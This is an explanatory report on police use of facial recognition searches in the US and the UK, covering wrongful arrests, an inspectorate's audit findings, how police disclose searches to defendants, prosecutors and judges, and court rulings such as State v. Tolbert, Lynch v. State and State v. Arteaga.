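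White reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that Judge Judith Levy called Woodruff's arrest and time in jail "troubling for many reasons" in August 2025 but dismissed her lawsuit. Levy held that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause, and that the officer wasn't immediately aware of any evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

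The two decisions are consistent, because Kilmer had no witness and the Detroit officer had one. Together they give police a legal reason to hold a line-up after a face search, even if the witness is likely to repeat the software's mistake. Holding one makes the officer less likely to lose a lawsuit, but it may make the suspect only slightly safer from a wrongful arrest.

### The other lawsuits and the police replies

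Dillon is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, the detective, the sergeant who ran the search and the sheriff of Jacksonville. His lawyers filed their amended complaint on 13 July 2026. His case resembles Woodruff's because a witness chose him, but his claim that the detective withheld evidence from the judge is closer to Osorio's. The sheriff's office said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*.

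Lipps sued Fargo and its detective for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city and the detective answered in November that the arrest may have been wrong but broke no law. They say investigators used the match alongside other methods, deny that the detective presented Lipps as positively identified, and claim qualified immunity. The city admits that it had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training of its own, but stresses that other agencies ran the searches. After the case, the Fargo police department said it would stop using information from West Fargo's system and supervise facial recognition leads more closely.

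A third pending suit, in Reno, Nevada, began with a match from a casino's facial recognition system. According to the amended complaint, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest of the plaintiff, a man named Killinger, should never have happened, because a match required corroboration and there was none. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes the complaint.

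In Florida, each agency publicly placed the responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database used across Florida, said results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base probable cause on one. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose sergeant had reported the "93% match", said that if an officer came to him with only a facial recognition hit, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

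That sheriff's office was also responsible for Richardson's arrest, which followed an 85% match. It said that its detectives use every available resource and that people should not assume facial recognition was the deciding factor. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* identified only one other investigative step, the line-up. Richardson says the arrest cost him his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

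These replies are mostly accurate about the rules, but people later in the process can check only the information they receive. If the complaint is right about what the sergeant and the detective left out, prosecutors and the judge knew much less about the match than the people who made and used it.

### How many wrongful arrests are known

By June 2026 the ACLU, whose count is the one usually cited, had identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after a false match. In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. In September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a policing research and reform group, put the number of wrongful arrests at 16 or more.

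The ACLU's complaint names 14 of the people, including Dillon. It doesn't name Osorio or Killinger, so it isn't clear whether the count includes either man. Some cases take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, and the public learned of it in April 2026. The count is therefore a minimum, and it will probably rise even if police make no more mistakes.

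The Washington Post examined documents from 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their face searches. It reported in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this violated the department's own policy.

The Post found that in 15 of the 23 departments, officers had at some point treated a match as enough for an arrest, so an innocent person's safety depended on the software and the reviewer being right. In that respect, the finding is more worrying than the count of wrongful arrests. Many of the people arrested may have been guilty, however, and the 23 departments were not a random sample, since most departments keep no such records.

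### What inspectors found in England and Wales

Britain has no similar list of wrongful arrests. Besides Choudhury, the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, who ended up in court. But in November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a national inspection of retrospective searches, which gives a wider view than individual cases.

The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally knew to corroborate a match, but some others treated results as evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action" (inspectors' report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*). Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, which means many matches go to the officers least able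 to judge them.

The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database at the same time. A match doesn't meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Investigators who don't use the database themselves and only receive a name from an operator may know less than the respondents, especially since most of the existing guidance and training is for operators.

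Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face searches. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which the inspectors cite, show how the 43 forces in England and Wales had done:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

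Only 12 forces had demonstrably met the minimum. The others were less likely to find their mistakes, though they may not have made more of them. Big Brother Watch interprets the report as showing that forces also fail to record how they use the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any documented reason. The inspectors could not determine whether the software's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

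They also found custody photographs in the gallery that police should have deleted. Choudhury says police took his photograph in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out and officers mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge and kept the picture. It isn't clear whether the rules required police to delete it, but the search could not have returned the photograph if police had deleted it.

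The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027, and mandatory training to be in place by December 2027, when a new national facial recognition system is due.

### What police say the searches achieve

British officials cite some successes. A court jailed Craig Walters for life in 2021 for attacking a woman he had followed off a bus. South Wales Police had arrested him within 48 hours by searching with images from security cameras, including those on the bus, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). The factsheet also cites a study by the same force, in which identifying a suspect took about 14 days without a facial recognition search and typically minutes with one. The shorter time presumably doesn't include corroborating the match.

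HMICFRS agrees that the searches can be valuable. It notes that they have reduced the need for police to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals, which also spares some innocent people from public suspicion.

Broader claims are harder to check, such as Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood's claim that facial recognition has taken thousands of dangerous criminals off the streets. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* found 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year, and perhaps a few dozen more elsewhere, but those came from live cameras. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live use.

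Metropolitan Police figures give a better idea of how much retrospective searching contributes. Between April 2024 and March 2025, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Facial recognition software accounted for 2,126 of those identifications, about a fifth, and people made the rest, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

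Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained these numbers through a freedom of information request and asks why police are spending money on technology instead of staff. He isn't a neutral judge, because he founded the force's unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces. The comparison also reflects less badly on the software than he suggests, since more than 2,000 identifications a year is a substantial contribution from one tool, and officers may have recognised the easier faces before anyone ran a search. The figures don't show how many of the identifications, by people or by the software, were correct.

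## Who is told that facial recognition was used?

If the razor suspect is innocent, one of the best points in his favour is that police came to him only because he looks like the thief. He can't make that point unless he knows about the face search.

The defence can be told about a facial recognition search in varying detail. It might learn only that police ran a search. It might also learn which image police submitted and which candidates and scores the search returned. Better disclosure would cover who reviewed the candidates and how, including whether a second person looked and whether anyone disagreed. The most demanding kind would cover how reliable the reviewer and the software are. A lawyer who knows only that police ran a search can't tell whether it returned one face or 243, or whether the person who chose the client as a match had any training.

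### More than 1,000 investigations

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (October 2024) provides the broadest evidence on what defendants are told. Its reporters requested records from more than 100 police departments that had publicly acknowledged using facial recognition. Departments in 15 states supplied records covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years. The reporters checked these against public court documents and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used the software.

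Officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Evansville, Indiana, police attributed an identification to a man's tattooed arms, long hair and earlier booking photos. In Pflugerville, Texas, they said they had found a shop theft suspect "by utilization of investigative databases". Internal records showed that facial recognition had helped in both cases.

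In Miami, police ran 2,500 searches in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned of the search. The department replied that it had sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding a suspect's social media accounts, but didn't say how often. Even if those uses accounted for half the arrests, and everyone who learned of a search was in the other half, only about 1 in 8 people in that other half would have learned of it.

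These departments weren't a random sample, and those willing to release records may be more open than the rest. The reporters also couldn't reach everyone, so some defendants may have learned of a search without public documents showing it. Neither problem seems likely to reverse the finding.

### The arrestee

American police generally don't have to tell suspects how they were identified. Detectives sometimes have good reason to withhold details in an interview, particularly those only the culprit would know, but the use of a face search isn't such a detail. Some of the wrongly arrested people in The Washington Post's account learned of the search because an officer mentioned in passing that "the computer" had found them.

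Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman whom police arrested at Maryland's request in 2021, didn't learn for years that facial recognition had identified her. A bank investigator had already told police in Montgomery County about the match when an officer there made the identification sound like his own judgement. "It's very obvious it's you," he told her, referring to surveillance photographs of a bank fraud. She offered to take a polygraph test and said that relatives could confirm where she had been. Police left the match out when they applied for charges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, and Williams spent six months in jail. By the time the ACLU complained on her behalf in April 2026, the three-year deadline for suing had passed.

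Because the tip came from a bank, a rule that made police disclose only their own searches might not have helped her.

Some police do disclose the search in writing. After a shop worker was killed in Baltimore in February 2026, officers stated in the charging documents that they had submitted an image of the suspect's face to a facial recognition database, according to CBS News' *Facial recognition used to capture accused East Baltimore killer with violent past*. Including such a statement takes police little effort, and it lets the defendant's lawyer ask for the candidate list and the reviewer's name, which a lawyer wouldn't think to request without knowing about the search.

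### The prosecutor

Prosecutors depend on the police file, so they may know no more than the arrestee. Miami's chief prosecutor, Katherine Fernandez Rundle, told The Washington Post that police had not informed her office of facial recognition searches in the vast majority of cases. In January 2024, an assistant police chief told a congressional panel that Miami was the first department to be "completely transparent" about facial recognition. That July, after seeing the newspaper's findings, he acknowledged that officers may not always have told prosecutors.

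The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, deliberately kept facial recognition searches out of its reports. Every search result carried the message "Please do not document this investigative lead." A deputy chief explained that Florida's public disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques, and said the department would reveal the source of a lead if someone asked in a criminal proceeding. But an exemption from public records law doesn't determine what a defendant should receive, and a defense lawyer has little reason to ask about a search that the reports don't mention.

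Most departments didn't explain why they hadn't disclosed the searches, but five defended not doing so. Pflugerville's spokeswoman said detectives use many tools and databases and don't list each one in a report. A few departments argued that they aren't required to disclose anything because they never arrest anyone on a match alone.

Face searches are only partly comparable to other police tools. Detectives aren't expected to record every database they open, but a vehicle registration check returns the registered owner, whereas a face search returns look-alikes whom a witness may also mistake for the culprit. This risk also weakens the argument that a match is only a lead, because the defence needs to know about the search to judge whether any other evidence is independent of it.

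In 2021 the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents big-city police forces, advised departments to disclose their use of facial recognition in discovery. Much of the period the reporters examined came after that, so the advice seems to have had little effect.

Publicity may have done more, at least in Miami. The police there said they would give prosecutors all their information on past and future facial recognition searches, and would train officers to mention the technology in incident reports. Rundle's office told all the local forces to mention its use in public reports. The office would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases, however, and Miami police left prosecutors to decide what to tell defendants.

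Police in Arvada, Colorado, produced documents showing that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022. But in some other places with transparency rules, The Washington Post found that police either seldom used the technology or weren't disclosing it.

### The judge who signs the warrant

A judge deciding whether to issue a warrant normally sees only the police side of the case. The main document is an affidavit, in which an officer swears to the facts that justify the arrest or search. No defence lawyer is present to ask how police got the suspect's name.

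The detective can leave the search out or call it something else. The detective in the Kentucky case described earlier called it "investigative tools". A Louisiana detective investigating the purchase of purses with stolen credit cards swore that a "credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, who lived in Atlanta. The source was facial recognition software. This wording is arguably worse than "investigative tools", because a judge would probably imagine a person whose honesty the detective had considered. Reid spent six days in jail in 2022 and learned of the search from his lawyer. Prosecutors lost the case after the lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole on his face and the culprit in the picture didn't.

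A detective can also mention the result but make it sound more certain than it was. This is the main dispute in *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland.

### The Cleveland affidavit

On 14 February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man, who later died. Detectives couldn't identify the gunman from the footage, but they tracked him on other cameras to the area around 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, on a live camera, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a shop.

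According to Calabrese's (2025) opinion for an Ohio appeal court in *State v. Tolbert*, detectives then sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares intelligence among police agencies. The centre searched with software from Clearview AI, whose gallery holds billions of images collected from the internet, and gave the detectives the name Qeyeon Tolbert. The detectives concluded that Tolbert was on parole and living in Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

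The search returned eight photographs, including two of Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). The centre's email called him a "likely match" because of "similar facial features" in the shop still and a booking photograph. The results carried a warning to treat them as leads and verify any identification independently.

The detective applied for a warrant to search the apartment the same day. He wrote that police, "utilizing the Fusion center", had "received an identification" of the man in the shop video. He didn't mention facial recognition, the other faces or the warning. The judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes. A grand jury indicted Tolbert for murder.

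The warning may have led the detective to disclose too little. It described the document as for internal use only and prohibited sharing it outside the agency or using the results in "any court filing". Someone who followed this literally could not have attached the results to a warrant application. That might explain why the detective left out the search, but not why he called the result an identification. Cleveland police also had no policy on using such reports, according to GovTech.

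### Two rulings for Tolbert and an appeal

Tolbert's lawyers asked the trial court to suppress the evidence from the apartment, which would keep it out of the trial. The judge granted the request in January 2025. He compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant and said an admission of unreliability would have raised a "red flag" for the judge who signed the warrant. Prosecutors said they could not get a murder conviction without the evidence, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*.

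The appeal court reversed that ruling in September 2025, but it didn't approve the affidavit. Calabrese found that the trial judge had skipped two questions much like those in the Kentucky case: whether the detective had made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and whether the rest of the affidavit would still justify the search. Under Ohio law, a false statement in an affidavit is reckless if the officer had serious doubts about its truth. Leaving something out can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or didn't care whether he did.

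The trial judge also had to consider whether the detective had presented a guess as a fact. In an earlier Ohio case, *Castagnola*, a suspect had talked about looking up someone's address in court records. A detective assumed that he had done this online, using a computer rather than a phone, and got a warrant for the computer without telling the judge that this was an assumption. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the suppression of what police found. It held that an officer may draw ordinary inferences but must reveal one that bears heavily on the judge's decision, especially if the reasoning is complicated.

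This rule seems to fit a face search fairly well. Whether Tolbert was the man in the video was highly relevant, and linking the still to his name took an algorithm and someone's choice among several faces. The rule may also be easier for the defence to use than the one on false statements, because the test as Calabrese set it out doesn't depend on what the detective believed.

The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed again. The second appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), and there seems to have been no decision since.

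The prosecutors' case is stronger than the omissions might suggest. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that prosecutors describe the face match as one part of a wider investigation. Detectives had focused on the address before anyone ran the search, and they later compared the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert. If the court strikes out the "identification", it will still have evidence that a man resembling the gunman entered and left a building the gunman had run towards.

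But the affidavit's clearest link to Apartment 1 was the parole address, and police looked up that address only because the facial recognition search had given them a name. The defence also disputes that the parole record showed the apartment, and says the footage from the night of the murder shows the suspect entering a different building. What officers found in the apartment can't justify the warrant, because its validity depends on what the judge knew when signing it.

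In *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert*, a brief for the ACLU, the Innocence Project and two other groups, Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson (2026) compare the affidavit with one in which an officer reported a witness's hesitant choice as definite. The comparison is a good one. The argument that the supplier's warning barred police from using the results in a warrant application at all is less convincing. The trial court accepted it, but judges may rely on some information in a warrant application that would be inadmissible at trial, and it isn't obvious why a supplier's warning should change that. Kessler and colleagues say their case doesn't depend on this argument.

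The detective could have honestly written, in one sentence, that a facial recognition search returned eight photographs, that two of them showed Tolbert, and that the fusion centre considered him a likely match. The judge might well have signed even with that disclosure.

### The defence lawyer

A defence lawyer usually learns of a face search in discovery, if at all. Tolbert's lawyers got the Clearview results from the prosecutor's office, and one of them, Brian Fallon, told News 5 Cleveland that he found the disclaimer when the results "finally" arrived (*Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*). The fusion centre has run searches for 158 agencies but would not name them to the station, so other lawyers in the area can't easily tell whether to ask about a search.

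The timing of disclosure matters because most American convictions come from guilty pleas. A lawyer advising on a plea has to estimate how a jury would see the evidence. A witness's choice from a line-up looks much stronger to a lawyer who doesn't know that police put the client there because software picked out the client as resembling the culprit. Miami's chief public defender, Carlos Martinez, didn't know how many of his clients police had found with facial recognition until reporters showed him a list.

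Even lawyers who hear of a search may not understand what police did. After a shooting in Washington, D.C., in June 2026, police searched Clearview's gallery with a surveillance image. They then ran the picture it returned of a possible suspect against their own booking photographs, which led them to Marquis Foster. The victim picked him from a photo line-up. "I've never heard of this before," his lawyer told the court. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* suggests that the two-step process surprised her more than the use of facial recognition did. The judge said prosecutors must supply the details.

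The two steps matter to the defence because, if Clearview had returned a picture of the wrong man, the second search could have matched that picture perfectly and still identified the wrong man. A lawyer told only about the booking photographs might assume that police had compared them directly with the crime footage.

The candidate list can help the defence, but poor candidates further down the list don't prove that the chosen one is wrong. In another Cleveland-area case, an assault, Clearview's results included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon of a Black man. These might lead a jury to dismiss the whole search, but Clearview's chief legal officer said that the first two results showed the culprit, who later pleaded guilty.

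### Why the reviewer is hardest to find out about

By the time of the suppression hearing, Tolbert's lawyers knew far more than the judge who had signed the warrant, but they had learned much more about the software's results than about the people who reviewed them:

| What there was to know | The judge who signed the warrant | The defence by the suppression hearing |
|---|---|---|
| That police ran a face search | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
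| What it returned | One "identification" | Several photographs, the "likely match" email and the disclaimer |
| Who reviewed the results, and how | Not disclosed | "Similar facial features", and the detectives' own later comparison |
| How reliable the reviewer and software are | Not disclosed | Clearview's general warnings |

Kessler and colleagues say the detective should have told the judge that the identification came from facial recognition, that the search returned several people, and that the results were only leads. They don't claim that this list is complete, but it leaves out who at the fusion centre settled on Tolbert, what training that person had, and whether a colleague checked the choice. The omission is a little surprising because the same brief argues that human reviewers make many mistakes.

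One reason for the gap is that police use words like "match" and "identification", which don't distinguish the software's ranking from the reviewer's choice, so a reader may not realise that a person chose the suspect. A lawyer may then focus only on the algorithm when the mistake came from the analyst's choice, as it did in Robert Williams's case.

Another reason is that the records may not exist. Even Detroit's fairly strict policy doesn't require the lead report to give the examiner's reasons. In England and Wales, police records have gaps, so a force might be unable to reconstruct the decision even if it wanted to. A prosecutor can therefore hand over the entire file without the defence learning why the reviewer chose one face over another.

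The reviewer's accuracy is even harder to disclose. Laboratories test facial recognition software, and a prosecutor could supply those results, although they may not apply to a blurred still. But no police unit has published an error rate for its reviewers on real searches. The defence could still ask for the reviewer's name, training and results on any proficiency tests. It could also ask which features the reviewer compared, to find out whether they relied only on a general impression.

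### The trial judge

The trial judge usually learns of a facial recognition search only if one side raises it. If the defendant pleads guilty without knowing about the search, it may never come up in court. If the defence does know, it might ask the judge to suppress evidence or order more disclosure, as happened in Cleveland and Washington.

American judges can also hold a hearing on whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury, which many courts call a *Daubert* hearing after the Supreme Court case that set the test. Tolbert's lawyers asked for one, but prosecutors said they didn't plan to use facial recognition evidence at trial, so Calabrese wrote in a footnote that the hearing was unnecessary. The court examined what the detective had told the judge who signed the warrant, but not whether the software or the reviewer could reliably pick out the right man.

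This follows from the purpose of the hearing, which is to protect jurors from unreliable expert evidence. The odd consequence is that a face search can supply the suspect's name and lead police to almost everything else in the case without a reliability hearing, because nobody will show the search to the jury. Prosecutors do sometimes try to use a search result as evidence, though. In Minnesota in 2024, a judge excluded one from a theft case after finding that the software did not "consistently produce accurate results", according to The Washington Post.

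### The jury

Suppose the razor case reaches a jury. Jurors watch the footage, the shop assistant points to the defendant, and the detective testifies that the assistant had already picked him from a line-up. The prosecutor can make this case without the face search. Introducing it would invite a challenge to its reliability and require someone to explain to jurors how the software and the reviewer reached their answer. Clearview's contracts with several police departments also prohibit using its results as evidence in court.

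Jurors may therefore overestimate how much independent evidence there is, because they don't know that software picked out the defendant for his looks.

The defence could tell jurors, but a lawyer has good reasons to hesitate. If jurors heard that a computer had picked the defendant out of millions of people, some would take it as further proof of guilt. The judge might also let the prosecutor respond with the rank or score, and a figure like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case sounds a lot like a probability of guilt. If the photograph came from an earlier arrest, explaining the search could also reveal that the defendant has a police record, which courts usually try to keep from jurors. In Tolbert's case, the affidavit was meant for another judge, but the trial judge still called its mention of parole "a little poison".

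Telling the jury about the facial recognition search makes most sense when the line-up is nearly all the prosecution has, because the search explains how an honest witness could choose an innocent man. An expert could explain this to jurors, if the defence can afford one. A lawyer can also ask the judge before the trial to exclude the line-up, without telling jurors about the software. Deciding whether to mention the search is easier for a defendant whose photograph came from a driving licence, because it doesn't suggest to the jury that he has been arrested before.

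## What must prosecutors disclose?

No general rule in the United States requires police or prosecutors to tell a defendant about a facial recognition search. Whether they break the law by not disclosing one depends on the state, what the search returned, and whether a judge thinks the search still matters once a witness has identified the defendant.

### The Brady rule

The US Supreme Court set the constitutional minimum in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, and an unintentional failure to do so still breaks the rule. Evidence is favourable if it points towards innocence or if the defence could use it to impeach a witness, meaning to give jurors a reason to doubt them. Prosecutors must also find out what the police know, so a detective can't avoid the rule by withholding the candidate list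 from them.

Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) the Supreme Court asked whether the trial without the evidence produced a verdict worthy of confidence, not whether disclosure would more likely than not have led to a different one. The candidate list may well be material if the prosecution has only the shop assistant's choice from a line-up, but it probably isn't if police found the stolen razors in the suspect's flat.

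Appeal judges apply this test after a conviction, when they can review the whole trial, but prosecutors have to apply it beforehand. A prosecutor who is sure the police have the right person will find it hard to imagine a document that could change the verdict. The rule is weaker still for defendants who plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a plea, and much of what a face search can give the defence is impeachment evidence.

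States can require prosecutors to disclose more. New Jersey's discovery rules cover anything relevant, meaning anything that tends to prove or disprove a fact that matters in the case. This standard is much easier to meet than materiality, which helps explain why the most important rulings on face searches come from New Jersey.

### The argument that a lead is irrelevant

Prosecutors rarely plan to present a facial recognition search to jurors, and many argue that the search is therefore irrelevant. Signorelli (2025), in *Brief on Behalf of the State of New Jersey*, made this argument to the state's Supreme Court in the case of Tybear Miles, the murder suspect whose sister and ex-girlfriend recognised him in footage. On this view, their evidence should be judged on its own, however police first got his name.

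Signorelli cites several courts that have ruled similarly. In *People v. Knight* (2020), a detective had looked at and kept only the first 13 candidates. The New York judge held that disclosing those 13 was enough, because police had not shown any of the pictures to a witness and had identified the defendant by other means. In *People v. Shah* (2025), another New York judge refused to order disclosure where the victim had picked the defendant from a line-up. The second ruling is harder to defend, because the line-up wasn't independent of the search.

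Disler and Reilly (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police*, add that the Constitution has never required prosecutors to tell the defense everything police did on a case. They point out that police can usually keep an informer's name secret if the informer won't testify.

Lerer, for the public defender, uses the same comparison against the prosecution. If an informer had given police Miles's name, prosecutors would have to tell the defence what made the informer reliable, whether they had a grudge and what police had promised them. Lerer sees no reason why the defence should learn less because the name came from software. I think most readers would agree that the comparison favours the defence, because secrecy protects informers from reprisals and software doesn't need that protection.

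The details of a search can help the defence challenge a match. They may show that another candidate lives near the shop or looks more like the thief than the suspect does, or that an edit to the probe image made the thief look more like the suspect. They may also show that the review was poor. Lerer cites a calculation by the US National Academy of Sciences in which a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each wrong face. On a list of 50 wrong faces, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 40%. Some systems let the operator see a candidate's criminal history or supposed gang ties, which could bias the comparison.

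Lerer also accuses the prosecution of confusing relevance with materiality. In a state with broad discovery rules, prosecutors should give the defence anything relevant, and its importance should affect only the penalty for withholding it. This argument doesn't help a defendant who can rely only on *Brady*, because *Brady* requires disclosure only of material evidence.

### Lynch v. State

Willie Lynch's appeal in Florida appears to have been the first to raise *Brady* over a face search, according to *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, a law review note. The Florida District Court of Appeal described the facts in *Lynch v. State* (2018). In late 2015, two undercover officers bought $50 of crack from a man who called himself Midnight, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. They later sent the photographs to a crime analyst, who searched for people arrested at the same address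 and then for people nicknamed Midnight. Neither search produced anyone who looked like the man in the photographs, so she ran a face search.

The software rated its candidates with stars, and Lynch ranked first with one star. The analyst didn't know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers his name, photograph and entire criminal record, and they decided that he was Midnight.

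Lynch's only defence was that police had the wrong man. He asked for the photographs of the other candidates, who numbered four according to Criminal Legal News. The trial judge refused, and the jury convicted Lynch. He was sentenced to eight years.

The appeal court rejected Lynch's *Brady* claim for three reasons. He couldn't show that the other candidates looked like him. His lawyer hadn't wanted to call the analyst, whose testimony would have supported the officers. The jurors had also compared the phone picture with Lynch himself and with known photographs of him.

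The first reason is circular, because neither Lynch nor his lawyer had seen the photographs. The third is weaker than it sounds, because jurors are no better than other untrained people at matching an unfamiliar face, and they already know whom the police suspect. But the case also rested on the two officers, who had both met Midnight face to face. One testified that he had seen Lynch in the area before.

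The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the ACLU took up the case. They argued that if a witness had said other people in a line-up also looked like the culprit, prosecutors would have had to disclose it. The comparison is reasonable, but software set to return several candidates will do so no matter how good the best match is. Knowing how closely the other candidates resembled Midnight might have helped Lynch. The Florida Supreme Court declined to hear the case in July 2019, saying it lacked jurisdiction, according to the blog post *Court Ruling Denying Criminal Defendant Access to Nonmatches* (2019).

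### State v. Arteaga

Lynch had to show that the photographs might have changed the verdict. Francisco Arteaga's lawyers, who requested information before his trial under New Jersey's broader rules, had to show only that it could help the defense.

In November 2019 a man robbed a money-transfer shop in West New York, New Jersey, hitting an employee with a handgun and taking $8,950. Police sent a still image to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to search again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the NYPD, where an officer ran a search on a still from it and named Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee and the shop's manager then each picked him from a line-up.

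Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, which the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) sets out in full. They fall into six groups:

| What the defence wanted to check | Items requested |
|---|---|
| Which software police used, and its accuracy | Name and version (1), error rates (4), results in federal tests (5) |
| How the software works | Source code (2), the facial measurements it uses and their weights (3) |
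| The picture police searched with | Original probe image (6), edited copies and a list of edits (7) |
| What came back | The defendant's photograph with its rank or score (8), what the scores mean (9), the candidate list (10) |
| The gallery | Its size, sources, upkeep and privacy policy, and who has access (11) |
| The reviewer | Report and notes (12), name, training and qualifications (13) |

Prosecutors turned over items 8 and 10, along with some handwritten notes by an NYPD analyst. The trial judge denied the request for the rest. She reasoned that the search had produced only a photograph of someone who looked like the robber, and that the witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest. She also held that the NYPD's records were outside the prosecutor's control.

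The appeal court reversed her decision in June 2023 and ordered prosecutors to provide the other eleven items. It treated the NYPD as part of the prosecution team because the department had searched at the prosecution's request and had already handed over some documents. Prosecutors called the value of the remaining items speculative. The court replied, in effect, that the defence could only speculate because prosecutors hadn't produced the items, the opposite of the reasoning in *Lynch*.

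The court still allowed the line-up evidence. It held that the reason police suspected someone does not affect whether the line-up was fair, but it also said that a line-up built around a mistaken match gives the witness no culprit to choose. These positions are in tension, especially given the Notre Dame line-up experiment.

Arteaga did not get the information, despite the ruling. Prosecutors said they couldn't obtain it, and he pleaded guilty in return for a sentence of almost exactly the time he had already served, according to Lerer. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that a judge had ordered him held in jail until his trial. That gave him a strong reason to accept the deal.

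### State v. Miles

The defence lawyer in *State v. Tybear Miles* soon copied the thirteen items word for word. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to provide all of them, and the prosecutors appealed. The New Jersey Supreme Court's unanimous decision of 24 June 2026 is the most detailed ruling so far on what a defendant can get.

The probe image was an Instagram picture, so a correct match would show only that Miles was the man the informant had recognised, not that he had shot anyone. Police reported that the search had "revealed a positive match", but the records prosecutors handed over were less clear. They showed two searches, each with ten results. Miles ranked eighth in one, and five different photographs of him took the first five places in the other.

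The second result is fairly good evidence that the man on Instagram was Miles, because several photographs of the same person came up together, but the first result is evidence against it. A lawyer can't weigh the two results without knowing which software is more accurate and why the operator preferred one result, and the words "positive match" don't show that the results conflicted. When asked for records, the State Police found no trace of a request connected with the case.

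A bystander had also pointed police to another possible suspect, in a note saying that the gunman had dreadlocks and the surname Collins. If another candidate was called Collins, Miles's lawyer would want to know. But prosecutors also have video that they say shows Miles arguing with the victim beforehand and walking away after the shots with what looks like a handgun.

The court ordered prosecutors to disclose the software's name, maker and version, published error rates, and information about the database and the operator. They also had to disclose material showing how police used these tools, including the original probe image, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The court thought this information could help Miles impeach the people who identified him, challenge the investigation or point to another culprit.

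Disclosure includes the reviewer's work. The court found it "difficult to imagine" that disclosure would leave out the analyst's report or the analyst's name, training and qualifications. The court's numbering is slightly puzzling, because it lists item 5, the federal test results, among the examples of how police used the search, but not item 6, the original probe image. This probably makes no difference, since the court mentions the probe image in words.

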